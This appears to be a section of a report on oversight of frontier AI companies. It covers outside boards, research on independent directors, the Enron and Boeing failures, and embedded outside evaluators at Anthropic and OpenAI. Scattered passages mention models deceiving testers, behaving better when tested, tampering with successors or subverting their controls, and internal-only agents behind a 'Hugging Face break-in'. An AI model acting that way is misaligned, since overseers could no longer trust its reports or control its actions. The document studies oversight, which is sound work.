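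The reply fails when trustees or directors must judge a technical argument themselves. The trust would have to do so if Anthropic sought its approval on marginal risk, and the safety and risk committee presumably does so regularly. Without testing experience, these trustees and directors probably depend on the staff who designed the tests to explain them. The trust and the board each had an empty seat in October. Filling both seats with people who have tested frontier models would greatly reduce this dependence, and the trustees could do it without changing any rules.

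### Advice at Google and Axon

Advisers are much easier to appoint, because management gives up no power. On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight outside members would meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of its AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her past statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before its first meeting.

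Google's council never gave any advice, so we can't judge whether its advice would have been good. But its collapse shows that a body has little protection if it exists only because management wants it. Seeking members with different outlooks can also be difficult. Google chose people who disagreed with one another, and many of its staff would not accept one of the disagreements. Employees need to trust an outside board enough to talk to it, and Google's council lost that trust within days.

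Axon's ethics board lasted longer and had some success. The company created it in 2018, and the next year the board advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras. Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial of Taser-armed police drones. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan for Taser drones in schools, which went well beyond the trial the board had just rejected. Nine of the twelve members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

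The members had studied police technology for years and told management plainly that the idea was bad. They had enough information and independence but no authority, and the chief executive went ahead anyway. Their resignations probably helped bring about the pause, and so gave them more influence than their vote had. But a board can use the threat of resignation only once, and Axon replaced this one with a new advisory council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with facial recognition.

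Resigning would be a weaker threat at an AI company. Axon announced its drones long before it could have sold any, which left time for a public argument. Advisers who first hear of a dangerous model shortly before its release have less time, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from explaining why they left.

### Binding rulings at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board has the authority that Axon's board lacked, but over a much narrower subject. Users and Meta can ask it to decide whether a post should stay on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Meta must carry out the board's decision unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but can reject them.

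Meta funds its Oversight Board through a separate trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take this money back if it dislikes a ruling, so the members' pay doesn't depend on any one decision. But the board will eventually need more money, and Meta decides whether to give it. Meta also chose the first four co-chairs, who helped it choose the other founding members.

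The board has ruled against the company many times. Its best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules contained no indefinite penalty, and it told the company to set a proper penalty within six months. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. The ruling was binding and effective, but it left the hardest part of the decision, choosing the penalty, to management.

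The board has had more trouble getting evidence. During the Trump case it asked Facebook about "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users' posts an extra review before removal. Facebook replied that the programme affected a small number of decisions. A newspaper then published documents, leaked by former employee Frances Haugen against company rules, which showed that cross-check covered millions of users. In October 2021 the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. The board could give Facebook orders, but it learned the programme's scale from the leak.

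Meta's largest decisions can also bypass the board. In January 2025 the company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, without following its usual procedure, but it had no power to stop them.

A similar board for frontier models would have a harder job. Meta can restore a wrongly removed post, but a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. A user whose post is removed also has a reason to appeal, whereas people outside an AI company might not know about a troubling test result. Finally, Meta's board can check a post against a written rule. Because no settled rule defines a safe frontier model, board members would often have to rely on their own judgement, and management could more easily dismiss their rulings as wrong.

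### Designing a board for AI models

Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier started from these failures in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). They divide the task into five choices: what the board is responsible for, its legal form, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. They offer options but no single best design. Their questions make it easier to see that each existing board is strong in some respects and weak in others.

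| Body | Who chose the first members | Strongest power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic's board | Electing four of seven directors | Slow, and usually has no say over a single release |
| Google's council | Google | Advice | Google could dissolve it at will |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Advice, backed by the threat of resignation | The chief executive could ignore its vote |
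| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, then the co-chairs with Meta | Binding rulings on posts | Relies on Meta for facts and has no say over major policy |

A company could combine the better features of these boards by giving a panel money that the company can't withdraw, as Meta did, and letting members choose their successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. Its charter could also require the panel's written approval for any model above a set level of danger, so the company couldn't release the model if the panel didn't respond. The panel would need a deadline, or management could fairly complain that part-time members were holding up the company for months. Meta's board can handle urgent cases in two to 30 days, which seems about right if a panel has followed a model's testing from the start, but far too short otherwise.

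The panel would also need its own testers, or it would be ruling on management's evidence, as Meta's board did over cross-check. If management uses its own tests to decide which models are "dangerous" enough to need approval, it can keep a model away from the panel by finding that it falls just below the threshold. The panel should therefore be able to review any model it chooses.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

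None of the other four large American developers is known to have given an outside body the power to stop a release. Their boards of directors can overrule management, as any board can, but some are freer to do so than others.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. Under its 2025 safety framework, Google sends plans for handling dangerous capabilities to councils of its own staff. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a narrow majority of Alphabet's votes and could replace directors who opposed them. Neither has an executive title, so formally they are outsiders who could stop a model, but Brin has worked closely on Google's Gemini models. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when Google bought the company in 2014, but Google never said who was on it. They later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks failed in 2021.

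At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes. The outside directors can object to a release, but Zuckerberg can replace them. The Oversight Board can make binding decisions about posts, but not about the release of Meta's models.

Microsoft is in a better position because no shareholder controls it and most of its directors come from outside. Those directors could order the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to hold back a model and dismiss him if he refused. But under the framework Microsoft published in 2025, executives or their delegates make the final decision on a high-risk model without needing the board's consent.

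xAI has the fewest checks. It began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, and in February 2026 it became part of SpaceX. Elon Musk controls the combined company, so a director who tried to stop one of its models would have to defy the person who decides whether that director stays.

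## Whether outside directors improve oversight in other industries

No AI company has had outside directors for long enough to show whether they prevent disasters. Other industries have had them for decades, and economists have compared thousands of boards to learn whether outsiders make companies more profitable, more honest or safer. Outsiders help in some companies and not in others, depending largely on how easily they can find out what is happening inside the company.

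### Why simple comparisons mislead

Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, compared large American firms whose boards had different proportions of independent directors. They scored each board by subtracting the share of inside directors from the share of independent ones, then looked at several measures of the firm's long-term performance. Firms with more independent boards did no better than the rest.

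Bhagat and Black also found that unprofitable firms tend to add independent directors, which makes the result hard to interpret. If companies bring in outsiders mainly after bad years, boards full of outsiders will often belong to companies in trouble, and that trouble may hide any good the directors do. They saw no evidence that adding outsiders helped the struggling firms, but nobody knows how those firms would have done otherwise. The bias can also run the other way, since a well-run company may appoint outsiders because investors like them.

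A better test needs companies that change their boards for reasons unrelated to their performance. American regulators made such a test possible in the early 2000s, when they introduced today's rules requiring independent audit committees and boards with a majority of independent directors. Many companies already complied, but the others had to change their boards whether or not they were in trouble.

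Researchers can then compare how the two groups changed over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose profits rise by 7% at the companies that had to add outsiders and by 5% at those that didn't. The estimated effect of the new directors is the difference, 2 percentage points. This estimate is right only if profits would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the new rules.

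Even when rules force a board to become more independent, the change may exist only on paper. The rules' definition of independence allowed some directors to be reclassified while their relationships stayed the same, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017). The working paper described there uses firms where this happened as a "placebo" group and compares them with firms that had to replace directors. Anyone judging an AI company's announcement of a newly independent board should likewise distinguish between directors who were replaced and directors who were only reclassified.

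### Honest accounts

The evidence that outside directors improve oversight is stronger for accounting, where their job is narrower. Companies record a sale when they make it, even if the customer pays months later, and accountants call the entries that account for such timing gaps accruals. Managers can inflate reported profits by exaggerating these entries. To detect this, researchers estimate a firm's normal accruals from its sales and equipment and treat the rest as abnormal.

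Klein (2002), in *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management*, found smaller abnormal accruals at large American companies with more independent boards and audit committees. When a company made either body less independent, abnormal accruals rose sharply. This correlation doesn't prove that the loss of independence caused the rise, because a chief executive who plans to manipulate the accounts has a reason to remove independent directors first. But even that explanation implies that independent directors make manipulation harder.

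In Klein's working-paper version, however, the link between independence and less manipulation appeared only among audit committees on which independent directors were in the minority. Moving to full independence, as the new rules required, made no detectable difference. Klein also found less manipulation where a large outside shareholder sat on the audit committee, and more where the chief executive sat on the committee that sets executives' pay.

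If safety committees work the same way, OpenAI improved oversight more by removing Altman and five employees from its committee in September 2024 than it would by replacing one remaining member who has business ties. Altman and the employees had outnumbered the outsiders on the committee. The result about shareholders applies less well to safety, since a large shareholder may gain from an early launch.

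False accounts are also easier to detect than misleading safety test results. If a company books a sale that never happened, the cash never arrives and someone eventually notices, but a model that misled its testers may behave well for months.

### Loyal directors and departing ones

Stock exchange rules on independence ignore who was chief executive when a director joined. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) counts a director as "co-opted" if the director joined after the current chief executive took office, on the theory that such directors feel some loyalty to the person who brought them in. If a board of ten has eight independent directors, six of whom joined under the current chief executive, the board is 80% independent under exchange rules. It is 20% independent on the stricter measure, which counts only independent directors who joined before the chief executive took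 office.

The stricter measure of independence was better than the ordinary one at explaining how well boards monitored management. As the co-opted share of a board rose, the chief executive became less likely to lose the job over poor results. The chief executive's pay rose but was no more closely tied to performance, and the company invested more. Coles and colleagues concluded that not all independent directors monitor effectively.

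*Fiduciary duty or loyalty?* (Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues, 2021) came closer to safety by examining the penalties that American public companies paid for misconduct between 2001 and 2015. When the co-opted share of the board was one standard deviation higher, misconduct was 4.3% higher, or about $323,000 in fines, a trivial sum for a large company. But the pattern was stronger for environmental and workplace violations than for other kinds, and co-opted directors attended fewer meetings and put fewer items on the agenda.

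Misbehaving companies might keep their chief executives longer, which by itself would fill their boards with co-opted directors, meaning those who joined after the chief executive took office. Zaman and his colleagues therefore looked at companies whose chief executives died suddenly. A sudden death is unrelated to the company's conduct, and it resets the number of co-opted directors to zero because every remaining director joined before the successor. The link between co-opted directors and misconduct held, though the study covers only offences that regulators caught.

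A newer study, *Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025), linked co-opted boards to weaker environmental programmes, especially in industries where insiders know much more than outsiders, as they surely do in frontier AI.

Adam D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018, the year before Altman became chief executive. The other four members of the safety committee joined after Altman took over, so D'Angelo is the only one who is not co-opted. He is also the only one who has voted to dismiss Altman, but this proves little because none of the others was on the board at the time. The measure makes less sense at Anthropic, which Dario Amodei has led since its founding, because every other director counts as co-opted, including those whom the trust elects. The chief executive's influence over the choice of a director matters more than the date of appointment, which is only a rough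 guide to that influence.

Directors with no loyalty to the chief executive can still weaken oversight by resigning. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz argue in *The Dark Side of Outside Directors* that outside directors have reason to resign when they see bad news coming, to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work. After surprise departures, companies performed worse, restated their earnings more often and were more likely to face securities fraud suits. Some of these directors may have left in protest after losing an argument. Either way, the company lost an outsider when it needed one, and the public usually got no explanation. An AI company could require anyone leaving its safety body to publish their reasons.

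### Experts on bank boards

Banks are a useful comparison because their failures hurt people who never bought their shares. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), by Minton, Taillard and Williamson, found that American banks with more financial expertise among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. This is surprising because one might expect the ideal bank director to understand finance and have no ties to management. These banks did slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it.

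Independence itself did not seem to increase risk. In an earlier version of their paper, which covered American financial institutions from 2001 to 2008, Minton and colleagues found that stock-market measures of risk were lower where more of the directors were independent. They also considered whether powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts to approve their plans, but the evidence did not support this. Their own explanation is that the experts were doing their job, because risk looked profitable for shareholders and these directors understood it well enough to support it.

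Fernandes and Fich (2009) studied 398 American banks and found more favorable results. Banks whose outside directors had more financial experience had better stock performance during the crisis, were less likely to fail, and received less bailout money. The two studies cover different banks, and neither team could assign experts to banks at random, so they don't establish whether expertise makes boards more or less careful.

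Minton and her colleagues give us reason to ask what an expert director is trying to achieve. Someone who understands frontier models can use that knowledge to spot a dangerous one, or to explain to nervous colleagues why a launch is worth the risk. Most bank directors had no instruction on this point, but OpenAI's agreement with California addresses it on paper by requiring directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety.

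In the most encouraging study of banks, much of the credit goes to an insider, the chief risk officer. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) used hand-collected data to index how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organised risk control. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive who earned a salary close to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often. Banks that scored well in 2006 had lower downside risk in the two crisis years.

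The same held over the whole period from 2000 to 2008, even within individual banks as their scores changed. That rules out the simplest objection, that some banks are cautious by nature, but a bank may still have turned cautious under new leaders who both promoted the risk officer and cut back on risky loans.

A chief risk officer works for the bank, so this is evidence for pairing a senior insider with active outsiders. Under OpenAI's published rulebook, nobody has a comparable position, and the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The safety committee could copy the banks with little effort by insisting on a say in the pay and dismissal of whoever leads the safety tests.

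### Injuries and recalls

Workplace injuries are closer to the harms that worry critics of AI companies, because they fall on people who have no vote for the board. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang studied them using the 2003 listing rules, and summarise the work in *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). At companies that had to adopt an independent board, injury and illness rates fell by 9% of the sample average, compared with companies that already had one. The chance that a workplace violated federal safety standards fell by 17% of its average.

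The affected companies spent more on safety relative to their assets and sales, and more often tied the chief executive's pay to safety targets, which may help explain the improvement. The improvement was larger where the company faced more media coverage or a greater risk of lawsuits over labour matters, which fits the idea that outside directors worry about their reputations. It was concentrated in companies whose largest investors held shares for the long term and favoured good treatment of employees.

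The sample covered 377 companies and nearly 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces between 1996 and 2008, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. But only 88 of the companies had to change, and before the rules they had almost 4.4 more injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers than the others. Companies with that many accidents have more room to improve and more pressure to do so, from insurers and regulators as well as directors, so some of the 9% improvement might have happened anyway.

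Another team studied the same reform and found the opposite result. *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper presented at an accounting conference in 2022, reports that injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards, and that these companies became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. Its explanation is that outside directors may press for higher short-term earnings, which managers can deliver by cutting safety budgets. Guo and Wang's study gives more detail, but the two studies disagree on both the result and the mechanism, so the 9% figure is not settled.

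In both explanations, outside directors do what shareholders want, or what they think shareholders want. The explanations differ on whether shareholders want fewer injuries. So a safety board's effect may depend less on how many outsiders it has than on who can remove them.

Research on recalls has mostly tested features of companies other than outside directors. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* covers 4,271 recalls of medical products by 92 companies between 2002 and 2013. As boards added women, companies recalled more products with minor faults, which they could most easily have ignored. Friedman reports in *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards* that companies with women on the board announced recalls for the most dangerous faults 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards.

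Most of these women were presumably outside directors, so the figures can't separate the effect of adding women from that of adding outsiders. They do suggest that a board's makeup can affect how quickly a company admits that a product is dangerous. The delay before such an admission would be worth measuring at AI companies too.

*Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021) reports that long-serving chief executives are less likely to issue recalls than new ones. The paper suggests a permanent board committee on product quality, which makers of cars, drugs and medical devices often have. Very few of the consumer goods companies in the study had one, whereas the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic both have a safety committee.

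### What a chief executive tells a strict board

An independent, expert and conscientious director can still approve a bad decision because nobody mentioned the problem. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, 2007) explains why a board's strictness might itself cause this. The paper's mathematical model starts from the fact that boards both advise and monitor the chief executive, and that both jobs require information the chief executive has.

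In the model, the shareholders first decide how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the company that the board doesn't know, and chooses whether to share it. Next, the board decides how closely to monitor the chief executive. The more closely it monitors, the more likely it is to take over the decision. Otherwise, the chief executive decides, with the board's advice if the board knows enough to advise.

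Sharing improves the advice. It also makes interference more likely, because a board that understands the situation can do more good by taking over. The chief executive, who enjoys control and whose preferred project is not quite the one that shareholders would choose, has to weigh one against the other. In simplified form, the chief executive shares if

*A* > *p* × *L*

where *A* is what the advice is worth to the chief executive, *p* is how much sharing raises the chance that the board takes over, and *L* is what the chief executive loses if it does. An independent board has a higher *p*. Past a certain point the chief executive stops talking, and the board can neither advise nor monitor well. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders are sometimes better off with a board that is friendly to management.

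What this could mean for safety can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the chief executive values the board's advice at 2 and values keeping control at 10, and so shares information only if *p*, the chance that the board steps in, is below 20%. A friendly board steps in 15% of the time when it hears of a danger, and a strict board does so 80% of the time. Now suppose 100 dangerous models come up for release.

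| Board | Dangers it hears about | Releases it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly, relying on the chief executive | 100 | 15 |
| Strict, with few sources of its own | 10 | 8 |
| Strict, with its own testers | 50 | 40 |
| Strict, where the chief executive must disclose everything | 100 | 80 |

The strict board does worse than the friendly one if it depends on goodwill for its information, but it does better once its own sources reveal about 19 of the 100 dangers. So the model counts against independent boards only at companies that won't give them any other source of information.

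The model also assumes that the chief executive wants the board's advice, which may be less true of safety than of strategy. A chief executive who thinks the company's own researchers know best will put *A* close to zero and volunteer nothing to any board that might interfere. One who is afraid of the company's AI model has more to gain from a second opinion. The model leaves out other reasons to speak up, such as legal duties and fear of what happens if a director finds out later. Altman's board, for example, said it dismissed him for a lack of candour.

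Adams and Ferreira also consider two-tier systems like Germany's, in which a supervisory board sits above a separate management board. An AI company could similarly separate its advisers from the people who can stop a release, so that the chief executive could discuss a half-understood problem with the advisers without risking the launch. But the advisers would then know things that the safety committee ought to know. They would need a duty to pass on anything serious, and that duty would make the chief executive more guarded with them.

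### Cheap and costly information

If Adams and Ferreira are broadly right, outside directors should do well at companies that outsiders can easily understand and badly elsewhere. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas tested this in *When are outside directors effective?* (2010), using the same reforms as Guo and Wang. Adding outside directors improved a company's performance when information about it was easy to get and worsened it when information was hard to get.

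The details come from their 2007 draft, whose figures may differ from the published ones. It covers 2,897 American companies from 1996 to 2005. In 2000, 36% of the companies lacked the fully independent audit committee that the law would soon require. By 2005, those companies had raised the share of outsiders on their boards by about 11 percentage points. The researchers considered a company easy to understand if many financial analysts followed it and their earnings forecasts were accurate and close to one another.

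On average, extra outsiders made no clear difference, much as Bhagat and Black had found. The average concealed two large effects in opposite directions.

| Effect of 10 percentage points more outside directors, 2000–2005 | Where information was cheap | Where it was costly |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of assets | 2.9 points higher | 3.9 points lower |
| Market value relative to assets (Tobin's Q) | 19% higher | 31% lower |
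| Stock return over the period | 88% higher | 69% lower |

These numbers are too big to take literally. On a board of ten, 10 percentage points is one person, and it is hard to believe that one new director nearly doubles the return on a company's shares. The draft's method may explain part of the effect's size. Its main equation has no separate term for whether hard-to-read companies did worse overall during the five years, which is quite likely in a period that began with the collapse of the dot-com boom. If they did, and most companies were adding outsiders at the time, the equation would wrongly attribute some of the poor performance to the outsiders. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, since it held across three measures of information and three of performance.

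Companies seemed to know this already. In 1996, the share of independent directors was 6.9 percentage points higher at companies that were easy to understand than at those that were hard to understand. By 2005 the gap had shrunk to 2 points, so the reforms had pushed independent directors into the companies they would understand least.

At least on safety, an AI company looks like a case where outsiders find it hard to get the information they need. The three tests apply quite well. Few outsiders have enough access to judge a frontier model, so few can play the role of analysts. Those who do have access miss attacks that insiders find, as the outside firm Irregular did with GPT-6 Astra. Forecasts also differ widely, and many researchers would call Christiano's estimates of the risk absurd.

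This doesn't depend on whether the company is listed. Anthropic's stock-market listing will attract many analysts, who will make its revenue easier to predict but tell its directors almost nothing about whether the next model can deceive its testers.

This finding doesn't show that AI companies should have fewer outside directors. The study measures profit, and a director who delays a dangerous model may lower profits while doing the job well. The reason for the harm does apply to AI companies. Directors who don't understand a company make worse decisions, and on a safety board that could mean holding up harmless models while approving a dangerous one. But a company can make information easier for outsiders to get by giving directors their own testers and a right to question staff, or by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The study compares companies as they were, and includes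 none that added outsiders and opened its files to them at the same time.

### Enron and Boeing

Two of the best-known corporate failures of the past 25 years happened under boards that would pass almost any formal test of independence. In both cases, the problem was what the directors knew or tried to find out.

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Eleven of its fourteen directors were independent, and the chair of its audit committee, Robert Jaedicke, was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. In 1999 the board let the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, run private partnerships that did business with Enron, a clear conflict of interest. The partnerships helped Enron hide losses and debt, and Fastow made at least $30 million from them.

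The directors saw the danger. They required other executives to approve each deal and asked for an annual review, but the reviews were short, and the directors didn't learn how much Fastow was making until the autumn of 2001. They later said that management and the auditors had kept crucial facts from them. A US Senate subcommittee (2002) rejected this defence in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*, noting that the auditors had told the audit committee in early 1999 that some of Enron's accounting was high-risk. It also found that Enron had paid one outside director consulting fees and given money to institutions connected with others. These ties were similar to those that later troubled the judge in the Oracle case.

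Both sides were partly right. Management did conceal information, but the board had just allowed the finance chief to trade with the company, so it had every reason to ask for the accounts of those trades. Some AI companies also have safeguards that consist of asking one executive to check another.

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was the only director who worked for Boeing. The other directors included a retired admiral and a former head of Continental Airlines, so some of them knew about dangerous machines.

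Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors, and in September 2021 Judge Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed their main claim to go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Zurn applied the rule from *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the case about listeria in ice cream, and treated aircraft safety as "mission critical" for an aircraft maker. According to the complaint, which drew on Boeing's internal records, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and the audit committee dealt with risk but concentrated on finance. The complaint also alleged that the board had no regular time for discussing safety and did not require management to report on it.

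Zurn held that these facts, if true, supported the conclusions that the directors had made no good faith effort to set up a way of monitoring safety and had then ignored the warning from the first crash. After that crash, management assured the directors that the aircraft was safe, and the directors did not order their own investigation before the second. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, so the allegations never went to trial. As part of the settlement, Boeing agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation or product safety.

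Enron's directors had heard about the partnerships and didn't press for details, whereas Boeing's had no routine through which they could expect to hear about a faulty design. Even a good reporting system can miss dangers the board didn't expect. OpenAI's safety committee has a reporting routine, but it didn't cover the experimental models behind the Hugging Face break-in.

Two disasters can't show that independent boards fail more often than others. Most large American companies have such boards, so most large corporate disasters will happen under them.

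### From profits to catastrophes

Nearly all of this research measures things that happen often, such as quarterly profits, odd accounting entries or injured workers. The harm that most worries critics of AI companies may never have happened before, and researchers can't use the same methods to study it. Only about six large American companies develop frontier models, so ten years would yield about 60 company-years of data. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year with a board of insiders, and half that with outsiders. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 55% with insiders and 74% with outsiders. That outcome is more likely than not in both cases, and it would tell us very little about which boards were better.

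The incentives differ too. An injured worker costs the employer money in compensation, lawsuits and lost labour, so even a board that cares only about shareholders has some reason to prevent injuries. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could cost the public far more than the company is worth, but shareholders can't lose more than their shares. Directors who served those shareholders would accept too much risk, as Minton and her colleagues think the bank experts did. This gives some support to OpenAI's rule about the mission and to Anthropic's trust, which both try to change whom directors serve.

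Guo and Wang found that independent boards improved workplace safety less in highly competitive industries, and they suggest that competition already keeps companies from neglecting their workers. Competition may work differently in the AI industry, where the race to release models first pushes companies towards less testing.

The findings about information are the most likely to carry over to AI companies, because directors in any industry can't act on a defect they haven't heard about. The findings also suggest that outsiders could measure how long problems take to reach directors, well before any catastrophe. In the Hugging Face case, nearly two months passed between OpenAI's first warning and its discovery that its own agents were responsible. For every serious incident, a company could publish when its staff first noticed something wrong and when its safety committee heard about it.

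## What outside evaluators see, find and publish

Outside directors can vote against a release, but they may hear about a danger late or not at all. Outside evaluators, the organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims, gather evidence themselves, sometimes for months, but they can't delay a release. They can take a worrying result to someone with the power to act, or publish it and hope that public pressure works. Their value therefore depends on what a company lets them see and disclose.

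### From short tests to desks inside the company

OpenAI has supported independent tests of its models before release since GPT-4, released in March 2023. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did 12 in partnership with the developers and 3, all on Chinese models, without any company's involvement.

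Tests like these usually came shortly before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late and too narrow. A dangerous model may do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every model in use, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face break-in supports the argument, because the models responsible were never going to undergo a pre-release test.

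Outside evaluators had already begun to get more access. In October 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, using unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. By late March 2026 a METR employee had spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the company's training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, although bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. On September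 12 Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, explains that the company can't show the public everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. They can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

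OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16 and gave each a narrower job:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and asking whether anyone would notice.
- METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run it sets its own priorities.
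- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, is analysing training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a specialist contractor's than an auditor's.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The evaluators at OpenAI |
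|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people, with access that Amodei pledged would be ongoing | Apollo Research: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Systems | Nearly the same as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, depending on the project |
| Contact with employees | About 15 interviews in an assessment that ended in October | Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
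| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can ask for redaction of non-public information and for a delay |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its conclusions, and Anthropic has no veto | Evaluators write their own reports, but Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic has no veto over what its outside evaluators publish, which is a real gain, and Boero (2026) put it in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Previously, evaluators had often needed a company's permission to publish. A short delay before publication can be reasonable, since security researchers routinely give a company time to repair a flaw before they describe it. But at the pace of model releases in 2026, a model could be replaced before a delay of a few months ended.

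OpenAI's evaluators have some protection against quiet interference. Apollo Research, quoted by Mowshowitz, told its followers that OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

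The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying of the OpenAI terms. If Transluce finds that such a model deceives its testers, it can't publish the finding. The models that broke into Hugging Face were also internal-only.

However, Transluce will also send its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and it can raise concerns with the committee directly. This may be the best feature of any of the agreements, because Transluce cannot halt a release, and the committee, which can, gets most of its evidence from management. A similar arrangement would suit Anthropic's trustees, who must approve some risk assessments without having tested frontier models themselves.

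### Publishing what an employee says

Apollo Research can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls its confirmation an "attestation".

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo, an outside evaluator, that OpenAI ran a safety test five times and reported only the best result. If the test records fall within the agreed scope, Apollo could look there for the other four runs and publish what the records show. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo couldn't repeat the claim, but it could tell readers that it had asked for an attestation and not received one, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

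The rule guards against the risk that employees can misremember, repeat gossip or know only part of a story, and a careful auditor would want a document anyway. But it also gives OpenAI control over claims that leave no records. Asking for confirmation may also reveal who talked, particularly if only a few approved employees knew about the matter, so an engineer who realises this has a good reason to keep quiet.

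### Is this employee-like access?

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees point out what evaluators have overlooked.

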